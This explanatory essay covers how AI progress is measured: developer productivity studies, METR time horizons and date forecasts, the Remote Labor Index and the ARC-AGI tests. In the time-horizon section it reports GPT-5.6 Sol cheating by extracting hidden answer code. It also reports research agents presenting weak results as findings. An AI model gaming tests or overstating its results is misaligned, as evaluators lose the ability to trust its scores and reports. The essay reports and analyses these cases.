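At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. But these developers knew their projects well, so they needed less help, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A beginner, or someone starting a small new project, might have benefited from the same tools.

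METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to reduce working time by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in working time, from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, both include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose this developer has one such task and ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, or by 45%. If the developer holds back the long task, the experiment will show no time savings.

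The slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026. The trial's evidence that people misjudge their own speed is still relevant to newer claims. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. That estimate came from a different group of people and concerns value rather than speed, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

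### From more code to finished software

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

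The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Other changes at the company make it harder to tell how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods may underestimate a gain that grows with use. The company also placed no limit on AI use, so most other companies would probably gain less.

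The extra code doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI systems reviewed 84% of pull requests. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but code that works today can still be expensive to maintain in five years.

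In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Amount with AI, compared with none |
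|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In a simplified version of their model, with two equally important stages,

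output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on the later stages, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The share of developers' code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it increases their output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the functions in US developers' Python code on GitHub, but that this has increased their code output by only 3.6%.

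### Complete projects and open-ended research

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

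When the index came out in October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, or about 38 projects instead of six. Some of the gain may come from better test conditions, since the spending limit per project rose from $30 to $150 for Fable 5 and a second AI agent was added to criticise the first one's work before submission. Still, a sixfold rise in less than a year is a good reason not to treat the original 2.5% as a lasting limit.

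The index also compares human and automated grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge that never opened the 3D model could easily miss how crude it was.

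Even these projects are simpler than many jobs, because the index excludes work that requires talking to clients or waiting months to see results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that improve on the index and two similar benchmarks to become more useful in practice too. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

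Newer models do better on professional tasks with clearly verifiable results. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6% of 122 tasks, and the best model completed 45.9%. Both scores are well above the record on the Remote Labor Index, but the tasks and models are different. Astra did far worse on this office work than on the very hard mathematics of FrontierMath Tier 4, where it scored 97.6%.

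AI research may be the most important kind of work for AGI timelines, since AI that could do it might speed up its own development. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage per question, plus computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

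The agents did all the programming without human help, but neither made much progress on its question. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and confidently rejected both. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems beforehand, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

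The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Top conferences also reject most papers by people, and Kirgis and colleagues did not test how well human researchers would do in six days. However, a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. Agents have beaten human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small model, but these two cases suggest that such results are weak evidence of whether an agent can choose a good experiment or abandon a bad one.

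### Why output might lag behind scores

Weak tests are one possible explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and real work. They must account for some of the gap in METR's study of pull requests, because no company in it had to adopt a new tool or reorganise its work. The study cannot show whether the models lacked ability or only a chance to revise. Researchers could find out by giving the models the maintainers' comments and counting how many second attempts the maintainers accept.

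Output could also lag because people need time to learn to use AI well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI multiplied output by an estimated 1.51 after three months of use and 1.99 after nine. But the models also improved during those months. When the researchers looked for jumps in output after new releases, they found one just as large for August 2025, when no new model had come out. An employer could separate the effect of practice from that of better models by keeping a random half of its developers on last year's model. If that half's output grew as fast as the other half's, practice would explain most of the gain.

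If another step in the work, such as code review, is the bottleneck, relieving it will help more than giving people better AI. A company could test for this by assigning extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams that use AI and to similar teams that don't. If the teams with AI then released much more software than the others, AI had probably been producing useful code that nobody had time to check. Otherwise, much of the extra code may have had little value.

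Finally, the studies may be out of date. The Remote Labor Index and METR's second experiment both gave better results for newer systems, and the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested already have successors. Researchers could check this by repeating a study with a new model, but they would need to keep the budget, software and tasks the same.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for AGI. Weak tests mean models are less capable than their scores suggest. Slow adoption and bottlenecks mean models already have some ability that isn't being used, so output could keep rising for years even if models stopped improving. Current evidence supports both conclusions. Human judges accept much less AI work than automated graders do, and reviewers have struggled to keep up with the code that AI already writes.

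### Why economic data are slow and noisy

AI could take a long time to show up in economic statistics, which someone who distrusts benchmarks might prefer as evidence. The company in He and colleagues' study needed ten months to reach its target, although its managers strongly supported AI and paid for unlimited use. Large investments in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and taught new skills. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on how little this investment showed up in productivity statistics.

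Economic data also reflect more than AI capability. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data cannot show which. The work itself also changes, which a count of the jobs freelancers used to do would miss. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that clients are asking for new combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects.

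Low productivity growth is weak evidence that AI cannot do the work. Strong growth would not show that AGI had arrived, because a narrow technology can be very valuable. Spreadsheets, for example, changed accounting even though they only do the calculations.

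## How a rising score is turned into a date

Forecasters who don't want to wait for economic statistics can extrapolate a trend in test scores. Percentage scores are unsuitable for this because they stop at 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures progress in hours of human work, has no such ceiling. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure but quotes the AI Futures Project's view that it is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

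### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Skilled people first do a set of tasks while METR times them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests stock trades, takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

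AI models then attempt each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. The same curve gives it about a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

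Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had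 mixed results on the rest.

### From a horizon to a date

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours on that day, reaching a horizon of H hours takes log₂(H/16) doublings, and the wait is that number times the doubling time. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away.

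The doubling time depends on which models the line is fitted to. METR (2026) found that it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, using a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Three working years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 301 days: March 2027 | 620 days: January 2028 | 761 days: June 2028 |
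| 131 days (models since 2023) | 443 days: July 2027 | 913 days: November 2028 | 1,120 days: June 2029 |
| 207 days (models since 2019) | 700 days: April 2028 | 1,442 days: April 2030 | 1,770 days: March 2031 |

Changing the starting year of the trend moves the projected date for a one-year horizon by more than two years. A later start captures a recent change of pace but leaves fewer models to fit the trend to, which makes it easier to mistake noise for acceleration.

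The required success rate matters about as much. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and grew at nearly the same rate. If they are five times shorter, every date in the table moves later by 2.3 doublings, which is 207, 304 or 481 days depending on the doubling time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the gap as a delay of two doublings. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, so tasks that models could do half the time would be done with 80% reliability 14 months later.

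Some jobs need much higher reliability, such as 99%. On a curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. That figure is extrapolated from the curve, not measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

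It is less clear which horizon would amount to AGI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates what share of working hours goes into tasks longer than a given length. Counting hours gives a very different answer from counting tasks. If a programmer does ten one-hour tasks and one 40-hour task, the long task is 9% of the tasks but 80% of the working time. An AI with a horizon of a few hours could do the ten short tasks but would leave most of the work undone.

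The horizon also applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some other kind of work is a hundredth of the one for software, 16 hours becomes about ten minutes. If both horizons double every 131 days, AI would reach any given horizon in that work 870 days, or 6.6 doublings, later than in software. The date of AGI therefore depends heavily on the kinds of work where AI is slowest to improve.

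Even within software, the hours depend on whom METR times. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take a maintainer one to three hours. METR therefore recommends thinking of a time horizon as the work a new hire could do in that time.

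### Where the measurements run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if its tasks include some that the model fails. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of at least eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

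Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

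Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as success rather than failure lengthens the horizon. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. METR did not consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

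The usual margins of error on an extrapolated line leave out much of the uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to horizons of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours and calculates its date ranges by repeatedly drawing random samples of the models. These ranges reflect how much the date depends on which models are used to fit the line, but they don't account for the possibility that METR's tasks are a poor sample.

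The same proportional increase in the horizon may also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from how often the models solved it and compared it with how long the task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Above and below this range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

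When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities directly and put them on METR's scale, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, which supports the trend in ability. It is less certain how further gains in ability convert into hours. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise in the same way beyond that. If tasks of a month and a year are about equally hard for AI, one good new model could take the horizon from a month to a year. If difficulty rises steeply after a month, the horizon could stall there while AI keeps improving.

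On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

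### How the AI Futures Project gets to a date

The AI Futures Project's original model uses METR's horizons to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecasters choose a current doubling time for the horizon and adjust it for later years. It may get longer if computing power grows more slowly, or shorter if AI speeds up AI research. They also decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The forecast is the date when the projected horizon reaches that length.

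The group's scenario *AI 2027* also used a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. One argument for such a curve is that a person who can manage a five-year project needs few new skills to manage a ten-year one. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 683 days instead of 917. Any number of doublings would fit within 1,310 days, so in about three and a half years the horizon would become infinite, meaning that the AI could do a task no matter how long it would take a person.

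Results from 2025 did not fit the *AI 2027* curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the curve showed four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in METR's table. If its 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, that would be 53 to 80 minutes.

Forecasters who expected steadier growth soon turned out to have underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In early March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but it was already half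 of what she had expected by December.

In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. The case for earlier dates that year combined new evidence with new assumptions. Opus 4.6 provided new evidence by completing long tasks that earlier models had failed.

METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 in January is harder to classify. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

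Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. This change of assumption removes 1.6 doublings from the wait and, on a straight line, brings the date forward by 141, 208 or 328 days, depending on the doubling time. The middle figure is more than a third of the spring revision. He may have had good reasons, such as seeing what coding agents could already do, but no test can yet show which requirement is right, because nobody has an Automated Coder to measure. When a forecast moves, readers can recalculate it with the old requirement to see how much of the change came from AI progress.

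### Objections to extending the line

Critics object that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are cleaner than real work. Witkin points out that METR acknowledges this, and that it also acknowledges that few of its tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. To test how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a novel situation. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length.

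But success rates rose about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, both rose 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that models reach a given success rate later on messy tasks but improve at a similar pace. The evidence covers only mildly messy tasks, though. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

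*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that progress is slower and horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks. According to the essay, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

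METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. These horizons come from just two points per curve, and the 80% ones lie well outside the range of the data. They still show how both sides could be right, since agents may be getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers gave the agents harder work.

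The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly does other things that would take people extremely long. *The latest AI scaling graph* calls the whole approach flawed for this reason, and also objects to the 50% standard. METR replies that length predicts success well on its software tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate. But Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

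Witkin also criticises METR for using times from a small and unrepresentative group of people. If their times are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same and the dates shift by a fixed amount. An error that differs between short and long tasks is worse, because it changes the doubling time. This seems to have happened when METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days. The engineers who estimated how long the tasks take had apparently underestimated the easiest ones, which made the early models look weaker and progress look faster.

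The main argument for extending the line is that it has fitted many models over a long period. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line only to models from 2023 onwards, without the shortest tasks, and found a doubling time of 191 days, close to their estimate at the time of 212 days for the whole period since 2019. METR has also found exponential growth in several other fields, though from different starting levels. An exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

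A good fit to past data cannot rule out a later slowdown. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of one, but it also explains that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Many readers of METR's 2025 study took it to mean AGI within five years, whereas Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that it is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. In the study itself, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the two faster trends in the table above, it would do so in 2027.

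Limits on computing power are a likely cause of a slowdown. Developers have increased it enormously since 2019, but they cannot raise their spending at that rate forever. If the horizon doubles every 131 days for three more doublings and every 262 days after that, going from 16 to 2,000 hours would take 1,432 days instead of 913. That would move the date from November 2028 to April 2030.

AI may also help sustain progress. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports the results of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This evidence comes from one company and an index of benchmark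 scores, so it has the same weaknesses as those benchmarks. If the finding holds elsewhere, even the 89-day trend could be too slow.

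## The ARC-AGI tests as an attempt to measure general intelligence

The benchmarks behind these trends mostly measure skills that developers can train for. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test of how well a system learns something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task does not show intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. The test he proposed instead grew into the ARC-AGI tests, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

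Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers or from millions of practice games, so its wins are no evidence that it could learn bridge.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks, given a system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

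intelligence = skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs a lot from the practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar game, but one used 10 units of knowledge and practice and the other used 1,000. By this formula, the first is 100 times as intelligent on that task.

Nobody can do this calculation for a chatbot, because Chollet's full version uses the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find, and the leading companies keep their training data secret. He therefore designed puzzles meant to give every solver the same starting point. They require only Core Knowledge, which one theory in psychology describes as the assumptions people are born with. These include the assumptions that objects persist and cannot pass through each other and that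 some things pursue goals, along with simple ideas about number and geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, and Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. This matters for timelines because, if AGI means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, a system with a huge number of skills acquired through extensive training might qualify even though it learns slowly, at least until its work changes.

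### A grid puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle in the ARC format. Real grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
             Input      Output
Example 1    0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 4 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 4 0

Example 2    2 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 3      2 0 3

Test         5 0 0      ?
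             1 0 6
             0 0 0
```

After the first example, the rule might be that coloured cells move down one row or that they fall to the bottom. In the second example, the 2 drops two rows and the 3 stays put, so only falling to the bottom fits. In the test, the 5 and the 1 share a column, which doesn't happen in either example. If objects cannot pass through each other, the 1 lands on the bottom row and the 5 lands on top of it. The middle row of the answer is therefore 5 0 0, and the bottom row is 1 0 6.

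Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are little help, but practice is still useful. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists objects falling as if under gravity among the typical rules, and a solver that has seen hundreds of ARC puzzles would try that rule early.

### Three versions

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history of the first two versions. In 2020 the winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train during the test. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

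ARC Prize (2025) calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark to pinpoint when AI moved "beyond pure memorization". Scores on the test jumped when reasoning models arrived, but a 20% score in 2020 came from brute-force search, so a system could earn points without memorisation or much intelligence.

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles that combine several rules. The conference organiser AI Engineer reports that ARC Prize tested more than 400 people on it. Every puzzle was solved by some of them, but not everyone solved them all. The first results reported in the technology magazine eWeek included 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0% for Claude 3.7. The best score was still about 3% in May 2025, but a table that OpenAI published in September 2026 lists a score of 95%.

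ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. ARC Prize does not explain the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
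|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few examples | Infer and combine several rules | Learn an unexplained game by playing it |
| Time people need | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 5 minutes per puzzle | Median of 8 minutes for a successful attempt |
| Hidden tasks | Semi-private and private sets | 120 semi-private, 120 private | 55 semi-private, 55 private |
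| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | About 3% (May 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Recent AI score | 97.5% (July 2026) | 95% (September 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks. These models run on the companies' own computers, so the tasks could leak, although the companies must agree not to keep them. ARC Prize uses the private tasks only for contest entries.

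### Scoring by efficiency

ARC-AGI-3's score depends on how many actions the AI needs to finish each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI scores 1% on a level if it needs 100 actions and the human reference needs 10, and 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the human. An unfinished level scores zero. At launch ARC Prize capped the ratio of human actions to AI actions at 1. In April 2026 it raised the cap to 1.15, so an AI now gets some credit for beating the human reference.

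Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An AI that matches the reference on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the reference on those three levels, it scores 10%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the first example would therefore be stopped after 50 actions and score zero. A model that finished every level of every game just within the limit would score only 4%.

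The score counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, or $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 per game. The score also ignores everything a model learned before the test. Experience is in the denominator of Chollet's formula, but a model that has practised on a million similar games gets the same credit for a quick solution as one that has never seen a game.

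### Which human the AI has to match

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical person might still fail quite a few games.

The human baseline for measuring efficiency has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of the ten players. The revised paper uses the median of the players who completed a level, or the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 14 and an AI 20, the AI scores 25% under the original rule and 49% under the new one.

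Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient reference cannot lower a score, so something besides the rule must have changed.

The new reference also gets stricter as levels get harder, because the calculation leaves out people who fail a level. If all ten players finish, the AI has to match the sixth-best. If four finish, it has to match the third-best, and if two finish, the second-best.

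Commentators have sometimes overstated how well people do. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. A player who finishes every level scores 90% if they use about 5% more actions than the reference, but only 69% if they use 20% more. About half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the reference, so people can't score above 90% as reliably as he suggests.

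### What counts as the system under test

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can remember. At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short instructions and no tools because it wanted to measure the model, not people's skill at building harnesses for these games.

ARC Prize had evidence that such harnesses can give misleading results. Researchers built several around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search its past moves. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a version of the game TR87, and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness.

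The Decoder describes the first game, TR87, as known and the second as unfamiliar, but TR87 is not among the three games the researchers worked from, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Unless they had seen it in some other form, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. This shows that the 97.1% score did not carry over to every game, but it does not show that harnesses can never generalise.

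The dispute grew in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's post, describes two problems with the official harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves but not of its reasons for them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allows only 42 screens.

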